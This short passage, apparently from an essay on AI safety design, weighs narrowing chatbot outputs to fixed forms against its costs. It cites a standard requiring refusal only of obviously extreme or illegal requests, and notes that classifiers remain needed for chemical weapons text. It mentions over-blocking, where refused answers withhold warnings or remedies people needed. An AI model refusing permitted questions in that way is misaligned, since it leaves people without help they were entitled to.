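Narrowing can do harm too. Amer and colleagues caution that a blocked answer may have contained a warning or remedy that someone needed. A general chatbot also can't replace most of its answers with fixed forms. The Standardization Administration of China's standard requires services to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others.

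The approach works best for products with a narrow purpose and for agents that act through a few well-defined tools. It can't replace Anthropic's classifiers for chemical weapons, because delivering the text is itself the harmful event, and the model must still be able to discuss the rest of chemistry.
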